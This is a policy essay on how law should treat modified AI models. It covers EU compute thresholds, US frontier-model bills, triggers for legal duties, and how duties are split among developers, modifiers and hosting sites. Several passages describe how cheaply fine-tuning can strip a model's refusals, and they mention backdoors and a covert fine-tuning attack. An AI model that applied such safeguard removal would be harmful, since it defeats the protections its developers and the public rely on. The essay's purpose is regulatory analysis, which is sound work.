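Critics also worry that copies weaken the incentive to develop drugs. Pitts asks why a company would pay for clinical trials if a competitor can skip them, add a vitamin and sell to the same customers. The Department of Justice had made much the same argument when it defended the limits in section 503A. How much damage this has done so far is unclear. Semaglutide and tirzepatide remained valuable enough for their makers to fight over, but companies might be more easily discouraged from developing less profitable drugs.

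### When the condition for an exception lapses

The shortage exception worked as Congress intended while the shortage lasted. It went wrong because the FDA could declare the shortage over on a particular date, but the demand, the suppliers and the customers remained. Even if sellers lost their lawsuits, they could move to the exception for individual need, which has no end date and depends on records that the FDA sees only when it inspects. The Empower letter came almost seventeen months after the grace period for pharmacies selling semaglutide ran out.

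American Action Forum suggests fixed timetables for winding down copies, a measurable definition of "inordinate amounts", clearer duties for telehealth companies, and stronger reporting of harm by high-volume compounders. Reporting seems the most useful to have from the start, since compounders have a reason to accept it in return for permission to copy. With monthly sales figures, the FDA could have seen which pharmacies kept selling at the same rate after the deadline and inspected those first. Changing the statute will be hard, though. JD Supra's *A "New Era" of Consumer Medicine?* questions whether sections 503A and 503B are enough for what the FDA wants to do and suggests that compounding is a low priority for Congress.

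Anyone drafting a temporary exemption for modified AI models would likewise have to decide in advance who declares the condition over, how long modifiers have after that, and what they must report in the meantime. The FDA has since made an exception with no stated end date, allowing section 503A pharmacies in October 2026 to compound six other peptides. NCPA's *FDA grants enforcement discretion to compounding six peptides* (2026) notes that the agency did not say how long the permission will last.

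## Choosing which modifications trigger legal duties

A *trigger* is a fact about a modification that makes a legal duty apply. For example, a compounding pharmacy can lose its legal protection because of the strength of a dose, the number of prescriptions it fills in a month, or the reason a doctor gives for changing an approved product. Lawmakers have tried four triggers so far for modified AI models: the amount of computing the modifier used, a change in the model's capability or risk, a change in how a developer makes the model available, and the purpose of the modification.

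An ideal trigger would pick out the modifications that matter, be easy to measure, and be hard to avoid. None of the four meets all three criteria. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. Purpose can be very informative, but people can lie about it.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, the organization that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most have to keep technical documentation. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, limit their *systemic risks* (large-scale dangers to public health or security, for example) and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point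 operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than one-third as much computing as the original training did. The usual estimate of training computation is

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are, for practical purposes, the model's weights. For each token, training needs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and another four to work out how to adjust the weights.

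Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training took

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

so the threshold for a modifier is 2.1 × 10^24. A hospital that fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of clinical notes uses

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP,

or 0.002% of the threshold. The model's size appears in both sums and cancels out. To cross the line, the hospital would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, which is five trillion. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round figures, for illustration), the hospital's run would cost about $60, and the smallest run that reaches the threshold would cost about $2.9 million.

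Other modifications fall even further below the threshold. Training a set of add-on weights takes roughly a third less compute than full fine-tuning, because the frozen weights don't need adjusting. Training out the model's refusals with 100 examples of 500 tokens each takes 2.1 × 10^16 FLOP per pass through the data, a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Averaging two models of this size takes around 2 × 10^11 operations and involves no training.

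If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. These thresholds are usually lower than the ones based on the real figure, because 10^25 and 10^23 are roughly the smallest amounts of computing that put a model in each group. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model had kept its token count secret, the modifier's threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and fine-tuning on about 80 billion tokens would cross it.

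The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. It explains that the Act balances innovation against regulation, so not every fine-tuned model should count as a new one. It wants most developers to build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden", and expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those who do must document only their changes and the new training data.

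This rule is sensible for documentation. If a modifier adds 100 million training tokens to the original 15 trillion, the original developer's summary of the training data is still almost entirely accurate. But the developer's safety results may no longer be accurate, because a very small amount of training can undo a model's refusals.

Using a fraction also makes the rule weaker for stronger models. A modification that uses 10^23 FLOP is half the original computing for a model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the modifier becomes a provider. The same modification is only 0.1% of the original for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, so the modifier takes on no duties, even though an overseer would worry more about this model.

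Modifiers can avoid the threshold, but doing so is seldom worth the trouble because few get near it. If three companies in a row each added 30% to the total computing used so far, the last version would have taken 2.2 times as much as the original, and no company would have crossed the one-third threshold. The Commission could respond by adding the steps together, since it says that each case needs its own assessment.

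The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

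### The American threshold, and whose computing counts

American lawmakers have settled on a fixed number of training operations. California's SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, applies to *frontier models*, defined as broadly trained, adaptable models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law define the term in much the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same number, although its printed text has "10✖26", which would be 260.

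| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Who has the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much as in California |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Signed July 6, 2026 | Much as in California, with yearly independent audits |
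| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026; no floor vote | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |

In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a push for states to build a national framework because Congress hasn't built one. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) lists audits among the law's main requirements, and these go beyond California's law.

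None of these texts sets a threshold for the modification itself. Suppose a ten-person company downloads a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, then fine-tunes it with 10^20 more. The new version still appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But the duties fall on *frontier developers*, so the company has them only if it now counts as one.

Under California law, the company almost certainly hasn't become a frontier developer. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold, and this company has used a millionth of that. The count does include any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but this clause is most likely meant to stop a developer from splitting its own training into stages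 that each fall below the threshold. Using it to add the computing from somebody else's training run to a small company's total would be a stretch.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear because it omits the words about what the person has used. It covers an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing. The ten-person company qualifies if fine-tuning is a kind of training and the computing total includes the original run, but not if "using" refers only to what the entity itself used. The narrow reading is more plausible, since the broad one would cover almost any business that fine-tunes a large enough open-weight model. The sponsors' June discussion draft avoided the problem because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it excluded anyone with gross revenue of $50 million or less from being a frontier developer. The July bill keeps the $50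 million figure only for *large* frontier developers, so small companies no longer have that protection.

A small company covered under this reading would have to publish a report with every new frontier model and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The report would be short, with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Reports also cover the results of risk assessments under the developer's safety framework, but only large frontier developers must have such a framework.

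The opposite problem arises when two companies share the work. Suppose one trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over the American threshold, but neither company used that much, so on the natural reading of SB 53 there may be a frontier model with no frontier developer. The EU rule is clearer. The company that fine-tuned the model becomes a provider because it used more than a third of the original training compute, or about 2.7 × 10^25 operations.

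California nearly adopted an explicit rule for such cases in SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. If someone fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and the modifier became its developer. With less fine-tuning, the result was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety duties extended to it. For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the fine-tuning compute threshold was close to the EU's one-third. But SB 1047's threshold was fixed, so for a model trained with 10^27 operations it was about a tenth of what the EU's rule would allow.

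Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the rule on derivatives. Fine-tuning thresholds also don't cover distillation. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely.

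The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the 10^26 figure by regulation, but not lower it. The department would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. This is odd, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is, if anything, a reason to lower the figure.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the bill's lead sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte's office says it would create a uniform national standard, and BillTrack50 says it would override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. If Congress passed it, much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted would probably lose its force.

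That won't happen soon. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) reports that on September 16 the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, wouldn't commit to a date for a committee vote and said it might not come until next year. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Guthrie had ruled the bill out altogether, but Mark quotes him as saying "I'm not saying nothing will happen". The sponsors have since released a revised outline. Faisal's summary of it covers outside evaluations of the largest developers and a new office in the Commerce Department, but doesn't mention modified models. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses in early January, when Democrats are set to take control of both chambers, so the sponsors would have to start again.

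### Changes in how a developer deploys a model

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a "substantial modification" as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a feature. A developer must publish a new report before or when it makes such a change. Because the definition concerns deployment, it does not appear to cover a fine-tuned model with its refusals removed.

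This trigger has two advantages. A developer can release a model's weights without further training, so a rule based on the amount of computing used for training would miss this irreversible decision. The release is also a single, public event, so an overseer can notice it without a laboratory. The same goes for a company that starts letting customers fine-tune a model it had previously kept fixed.

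The definition is harder to apply to smaller changes. A change counts as substantial if it requires a risk assessment, and the developer's own framework must describe how the developer decides whether one is required. A developer that doubts a new feature is risky will tend not to assess it, and without an assessment the change will look insubstantial. The bill tries to prevent this by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the department's rulemaking power as "narrow", so it is unclear how far the criteria could go.

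A developer could also try to avoid the report by calling its customers testers. Under the bill, giving outsiders access to a model doesn't count as deployment if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Ordinary testing needs an exception like this, but it would be hard to justify applying it to a "preview" with 100,000 users.

The bill also uses "substantial modification" in its rule on counting computing power, where California's law has "material modifications". California's phrase plainly refers to further work on the model. Under the bill's own definition, a developer would have to count the computing power it spent on changing how it deploys the model, which makes little sense. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, but the next draft could easily fix the wording.

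The main limitation is that the deployment trigger applies to frontier developers but not to people who later modify the model. After the weights are released, no later event triggers a duty unless a modifier somehow counts as a frontier developer. The trigger can make the original developer consider what modifiers will do, but it doesn't provide a way to identify which modified versions turned out badly.

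China applies a form of this trigger to the businesses that build on a model. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has to pass a security assessment and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China. If its service only calls a model that somebody else has already filed, it can instead go through a lighter registration with the local branch of the same agency. By the end of 2024 the agency had recorded 302 filed services and 105 registered ones. (Those are old figures for so fast-growing a market.)

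The lighter route covers services that call the filed model directly. A company that fine-tunes the model first isn't calling the version the regulator assessed, so it seems to need a filing of its own. The test is very simple, because it depends only on whether the model is the same one. When a service reaches the model over the internet, the company that filed the model runs it and can confirm that it's the same. The test is also broad, since it treats harmless and dangerous changes alike. China can accept that partly because it already requires filings from so many services. In a country without such a system, the same rule would mean assessing every fine-tuned chatbot.

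### Changes in capability or risk

The most direct approach would be to impose duties when a modification makes a model more dangerous. The EU has such a rule for *high-risk systems*, a category in the AI Act that includes software for screening job applicants or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. That rule applies to complete systems, whereas the one-third rule applies to the general-purpose models inside them.

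Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system has to pass a *conformity assessment*, a check before sale that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider didn't plan for in that assessment and that either affects whether the system still meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system if it is still high-risk, and the system needs a new assessment. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors use the same term with a quite different meaning.

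The amount of computing is irrelevant here. If the hospital in the earlier example fine-tuned a triage system on its own records, and the system became less accurate for some group of patients, the hospital could become its provider after spending $60 on training. The original provider can reduce the uncertainty by listing in advance the changes it expects, because a change that the first assessment covered isn't substantial. (This looks useful for AI models generally. A developer could test its model after several typical kinds of fine-tuning, and modifiers who stayed within those kinds could rely on the results.)

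The high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed earlier that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and triage, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In principle, this could cover a modified version that had become unexpectedly powerful through fine-tuning that used little compute. It's less clear who would then bear the duties, because a modifier below the one-third threshold isn't normally a provider. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a frontier model that posed an imminent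 catastrophic risk.

This kind of trigger tracks risk more closely than the others, but somebody has to test the modified model before anyone knows whether the duty applies. If the duty is itself a duty to test, a modifier who never tests the model will never learn that it applies. Hiring a laboratory may also cost far more than the modification did, and the American government's classified tests can't be bought.

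The results can also be hard to interpret. A legal threshold would have to be well above two or three points, given the noise in Han and Takahashi's audit. A modifier who knew the benchmark could raise a model's safety score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, and a backdoor could leave the score unchanged.

These difficulties are smaller when the harm is specific and the original developer has published its test. If a developer reports that its model came close to giving useful help with a biological weapon, a regulator can require modifiers who train it on biology to repeat the developer's test. A general duty to report any "significant increase in risk" would be much harder to enforce, because modifiers would disagree about what the phrase meant, and most would decide in good faith that it didn't apply to them.

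### Purpose

Some modifications are bad regardless of how they affect test scores. If someone adapts an image model to make sexual images of children, lawmakers don't need to wait for test results. In many countries, testers couldn't lawfully run such a test anyway, because it would involve producing the images.

The British government included a ban of this sort in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025. The offence is to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The word "adapt" covers people who modify models, and because possession and supply are also offences, prosecutors don't have to find whoever trained the file. In 2026, EU lawmakers added a ban to the agreement that postponed the high-risk rules. It covers AI systems meant for making such material or for making intimate images of people without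 their consent, with compliance due by December 2, 2026. It also covers systems whose providers haven't taken reasonable measures to prevent such output, because a seller could otherwise describe an unfiltered image generator as a general art tool.

Proving purpose is fairly easy in these cases. A training set of abuse images has no innocent explanation, and people who share such models tend to describe what they are for, since otherwise nobody would know to download them. Purpose is harder to prove when somebody has removed a language model's refusals. The modifier may want to help criminals, study how refusals work, write violent fiction, or stop the model from declining ordinary medical questions, and the resulting file could be identical in each case. A ban on "models modified for harmful purposes" would therefore cover only the modifiers who admitted to a harmful purpose.

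Sellers of altered weight-loss drugs had the same opportunity when they claimed to be meeting individual needs, and the FDA had to read Empower Pharmacy's prescriptions to challenge the claim. An inspector who doubted a modifier's stated purpose would likewise need to examine the training data, the advertising, and what customers used the model for. That is possible when the modifier is a company but much less practical when it is an anonymous account that has published one file.

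Purpose works better as a trigger when it is hard to lie about. The AI Act also makes someone a provider if they change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by turning a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants. A company selling such a tool can hardly hide its purpose, because it has to tell employers what the product does.

### Using more than one trigger

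| Trigger | How well it tracks risk | How easy it is to measure | How easy it is to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Poorly; very cheap changes can remove safeguards | Easy, from the modifier's own records | Easy, by merging models, distilling one or splitting up the work |
| Change in capability or risk | Best, if the tests are good | Hard; somebody has to test the new version and compare it with the original | Fairly easy, by not testing or by training for the test |
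| Change in deployment | Well for big decisions such as releasing weights | Easy for a public release, harder for small features | Hard for a public release, easier for a "preview" |
| Purpose | Very well for a few plainly harmful aims, otherwise poorly | Hard without access to training data and customers | Easy, unless the modifier has to advertise the real purpose |

Most of the trouble with thresholds based on computing power comes from using a single threshold to assign every duty. If modifiers above it have all of a provider's duties and those below it have none, it has to be set high, or hobbyists will need legal advice. A regulator could set it much lower if crossing it meant only filling in a short form. Other easily observed facts could work the same way, such as the publication of a modified version of a model that its developer found close to a dangerous capability. Any of these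 could trigger a duty to run a brief test, and more expensive duties would follow only if the result was bad.

The FDA's figure of four prescriptions a month works roughly this way. A pharmacy that fills a fifth loses only the assurance that the FDA won't take action against it, and hasn't necessarily made a dangerous drug or broken the law.

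## Dividing duties among developers, modifiers and hosting sites

Whichever trigger lawmakers choose, they must also decide who bears the duty. The modifier knows what it changed, though it may have little money or expertise. The original developer usually has plenty of both, but it loses control of a model once it releases the weights. A hosting site can take a modified version down, although it had no part in making it.

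Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. A government could regulate modifiers, require original developers to guard against modification, or pass no new rules and rely on lawsuits and voluntary guidance. They think a combination may work best, and they leave hosting sites to later research.

### Duties on modifiers

If the law puts duties on modifiers, a regulator can act directly against whoever made a dangerous change. Without such duties, the regulator depends on the original developer, which often can't do anything about a downloaded model. Clear duties also help well-meaning modifiers, who may not know what a court would expect of them. The duties could be light, such as registering, updating the documentation and reporting incidents. Heavier ones include testing the new version, restoring lost safeguards, and producing a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed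 by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Aviation has a well-developed system for approving modifications. A company that wants to fit fuel-saving wingtips to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires testing how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft. Minor changes require much less, while a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, in which a modifier could rely on the original developer's safety case and show only that the new version still fits within it.

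Placing duties on modifiers is difficult because there are so many of them. An aircraft company employs engineers, but anyone with a rented chip can publish a modified model. Compliance costs weigh most on small firms, which might leave the market or ignore the rules, and the regulator would need more staff to catch those that ignore them. There may also be too few people who can write or check a good safety case, so demanding thousands of safety cases could lower the quality of them all. People who fine-tune a model through its developer's service may also be unable to check their own work.

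### What original developers can do

Suppliers in other industries already have duties concerning how customers use their products. In the EU, companies selling chemicals that could be used in a bomb must check that buyers have a legitimate use for them and report suspicious purchases. In the US, makers of food additives must tell food producers how to use them safely. Williams and colleagues list similar measures for AI developers, and many developers say they already take some of them. Most of these measures work only if the developer runs the model itself.

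| Measure | If customers fine-tune through the developer's service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Test how foreseeable modifications change the model | Works, and the developer can repeat the tests later | Works before release; later findings can't fix copies that people already have |
| Leave a safety margin for modifications | Works | Works, but the margin has to be larger |
| Screen fine-tuning data | Works against obvious cases | Fails; the developer never sees the data |
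| Vet customers | Works, apart from false identities | Mostly fails; one approved person can pass the files on |
| Limit the amount or kind of fine-tuning | Works | Fails, except as a license term |
| Withdraw access | Works | Fails |
| State safe limits and risky modifications | Works, and the developer can enforce them | Helps careful modifiers; others can ignore it |

The safety margin, which Williams and colleagues call a buffer, allows for the capability that modifiers are likely to add. Suppose evaluators think a model would become dangerous at a score of 60 on a virology test, and cheap fine-tuning typically adds 15 points. The developer should then start to worry at 45. If it plans to release the weights, it should also assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and should allow for the best fine-tuning anyone is likely to attempt.

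These measures can fail even when people modify a model through a service. Harmful training data can look harmless, as in the covert attack on GPT-4, and nobody can test every possible modification in advance. Nearly all useful safeguards for open-weight models have to be in place before release, so the duty to assess foreseeable modifications matters most for these models.

A developer that is responsible for its customers' changes might forbid modification altogether. It might also keep long records of what customers ask its models, which would be bad for privacy. If the law banned it from training on certain data, it could have a subsidiary do the training, unless the law also covered whoever ultimately controlled the business. A regulator with powers only over original developers couldn't act against a modifier who got past their precautions. Williams and colleagues still expect rules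 for original developers to be necessary. That seems right, because there are far fewer original developers than modifiers, and only the original developers can hold back a dangerous release.

### Liability and voluntary guidance

Tort law lets people sue those whose carelessness harms them. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on its own notes and doesn't retest it, and the chatbot then gives a patient dangerous advice that the original would have refused to give. She could sue the clinic, the developer or both, but she would have to prove that one of them failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. She doesn't have the training data or the original test results, and she can't show that the fine-tuning made a difference unless she can compare the two versions.

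Lawmakers could help her by presuming that the modifier is responsible unless it proves otherwise. The contract between the two companies may also affect who finally pays, for instance if it requires the clinic to cover the developer's losses.

Liability is attractive because lawmakers don't have to predict which modifications will turn out badly. It applies only after someone has been harmed, so it places little burden on careful modifiers. But courts develop new doctrines slowly, and a lawsuit is no use against an anonymous account holder with no money.

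The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal bill by the policy writer Dean Ball (2025), would have courts in such cases consider how the developer distributed the model and whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct or change the system in the situation that caused the harm. If the clinic had downloaded the weights, it would probably have material control and the original developer probably wouldn't. The draft creates no presumption either way, though, so a court could still decide that releasing the weights was careless.

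Voluntary guidance is the cheapest option and needs no new law. Williams and colleagues would advise modifiers to start only from models with proper documentation and a way to report incidents, and to assess a new version if they suspect it is riskier. Original developers should explain which changes are dangerous and recommend tests for modified versions. Few hobbyists will read the guidance, but courts might use it to judge whether the clinic took reasonable care, which would give the clinic a reason to follow it.

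### A test for which modifiers should have duties

Williams and colleagues would issue guidance now, include modification risks in any regulation of original developers, and put duties on modifiers only if enough harm occurs anyway. For that last step, they sketch a test:

1. Did the modifier start from a model that the law already regulates? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier alter the safeguards in a significant way, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, the duties apply.
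3. If not, does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the duties apply anyway.

Starting with regulated models keeps the rules from covering thousands of weak ones. It also leaves out any weak model that someone has greatly improved, and probably many of the image models that people adapt to make sexual images of children. A ban based on purpose would still be necessary for those.

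Asking whether a modifier knowingly weakened a model's safeguards is an easy way to identify the clearest cases. Someone who trains out a model's refusals can hardly call it an accident, and the duties apply without anyone having to measure how dangerous the result is. Williams and colleagues would consider an exemption if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards. The word "knowingly" excludes a hospital that weakens a model's refusals by accident. But if the hospital tests its version and finds the damage, the duties presumably apply, which gives it a reason not to test.

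The third question is a backstop for changes that make a model more capable. A regulator could name some warning signs, such as a clear gain on tasks in a high-risk field, heavy use of computing power, or an explicit warning from the original developer. The developer's warning looks most useful, because a modifier can read it before starting and doesn't need a laboratory. But a developer worried about lawsuits might warn against everything, and modifiers would then stop paying attention.

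A modifier that meets the test must register with the authority, stating which model it changed, how it changed it and what it plans to do with the result. It must also show either that the change doesn't raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it has dealt with the added risk, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment.

A university team that removes a model's refusals to study them could comply by registering and by keeping the weights on an isolated server. Someone who publishes the same file can't confine it, and other people could remove any new safeguards as easily as the old ones. If an open-weight model is dangerous without its refusals, the test therefore comes close to banning the publication of versions without them, although Williams and colleagues don't describe it that way.

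The plan by Williams and colleagues to wait for better evidence has a weakness: news reports seldom mention modification, so a government may end up waiting for information that nobody collects. The FDA had a similar problem when it couldn't tell what section 503A pharmacies were making. Requiring only registration at first would impose little burden, and Williams and colleagues do say that such light duties could help a regulator decide whether it needs stronger ones.

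### What the EU requires of modifiers

The EU already puts duties on some modifiers. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the one-third computing threshold as an indication of such a change. If a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, the Commission may treat the developer as the modifier, because control of the weights is an important factor.

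For most models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, and its copyright policy has to cover only the data it used. The original developer has already documented the rest, and the new provider usually couldn't describe training it didn't carry out.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified version has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the extra duties for such models, including evaluation. The guidelines don't limit these duties to the modification. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. Evaluating only the changed part would also be hard, since a dangerous ability may depend on both the original training and the new.

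Responsibility for a modification below the threshold is less clear. The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), infers from the silence of the Act and the guidelines that the original provider remains responsible for compliance, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name. That would be awkward, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. The guidelines also define a model's life cycle as covering later work by the provider or on its behalf, with "different considerations" applying when somebody else modifies it. This could be read to mean that nobody may have to update the documentation.

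Orrick suggests filling the gap by contract. The developer could require modifiers to report their changes, allow audits and pay any fines they cause. This may work between two companies, but it conflicts with open-source licensing. The Act excuses providers of free, open-source models from some documentation duties, provided that anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer that added these terms might lose the exemption, although the European Commission does accept user verification and narrow safety restrictions in a license. Open models with systemic risk don't get the exemption, so their developers have less to lose by adding terms, but they would still have to find violators.

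The EU exempts open models from some documentation duties because public weights help research and competition and already let outsiders inspect a model. Supporters of open models have a good argument for this exemption, but a weaker one for an exemption from safety testing, since publishing a model's weights doesn't mean that anyone has tested it.

### When weak rules on modifiers backfire

A government might prefer to regulate only the businesses that apply AI, on the theory that harm occurs in use. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use an economic model to show that this can make products less safe. In the simplest version, an original developer first raises a product's safety from zero to s₀, and a modifier then raises it to s₁. Customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals s₁. If the two companies split the revenue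 equally, their profits are

developer: ½s₁ − s₀²

modifier: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster the more of it a company does.

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5 and each earns about 0.19. If the law then requires modifiers to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, slightly below the current level, the developer can stop investing. The modifier must then supply all the safety itself, and it still makes just enough profit to stay in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the modifier's falls to about 0.005, and safety drops to 0.49. Before the rule, the developer would have lost revenue by not investing, because the modifier would still have added only 0.25.

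With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, so safety can fall by up to a quarter. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over the split, a minimum of 0.49 still reduced safety. In a larger example with three modifiers in different fields, a minimum that applied only to modifiers made the product less safe in two of the fields.

Rules for both companies can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the modifier 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The companies wouldn't reach this outcome voluntarily, because each would earn more by investing less once the other had agreed to invest more.

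This shows that the effect is possible, but real markets may differ from the model, which assumes that everyone obeys the law, that customers pay for safety, and that a modifier can only make a product safer. It therefore doesn't cover someone who strips out refusals. It also assumes that the developer shares in the revenue, which is true when customers pay to use its service but may not be when it gives the weights away. For commercial modification, the result is still a good reason not to let duties on modifiers replace duties on developers, and not to set a minimum below what companies already achieve.

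### Regulating large companies instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes making companies the main target of regulation instead of models. Its sample rule covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing broadly capable AI. The paper compares AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug maker normally can't make a drug riskier after shipping it, so it makes more sense to regulate drugs one product at a time.

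This approach largely avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one, at least for changes a large company makes to its own models. The company would regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between those reports, it would disclose any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update. A company might try to avoid these rules by dividing its spending among affiliates, but banking and labor law already provide ways to treat related firms as one.

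Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach does little about changes that outsiders make. A hospital or a hobbyist spends far less than $1 billion, yet outsiders can make an open-weight model riskier after its release. They acknowledge that their approach may miss dangerous models behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that restrictions on possessing powerful models would work without close international cooperation.

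Under Ball's draft bill, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the new version. That label brings few duties, though it could alarm hobbyists. Only developers who have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years must publish a safety framework. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users must publish a description of how their models should behave if minors might use them, and so must anyone who develops a language model mainly for children. A three-person company that fine-tuned a model into a homework helper for ten-year-olds would therefore have to publish this description, but a hobbyist who removed the refusals from a powerful model would not.

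### Hosting sites

Many people get modified open-weight models from a few large sites, so one removal can affect many users. Under the EU guidelines, the provider is the person who develops and uploads a model, not the site that hosts it, so much depends on the sites' own policies.

Hugging Face bans illegal content and all sexual material involving minors, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party record of the company's terms. Before uploading something that others could use to generate child sexual abuse or pro-terror material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. The company can remove files and suspend accounts, and users can appeal by email. Hugging Face can also restrict a model that fits none of the listed categories, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy doesn't define the criteria or process for doing so.

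The site also displays the results of scans for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. These scans may protect a downloader's computer, but they don't test whether the model will help someone commit a crime.

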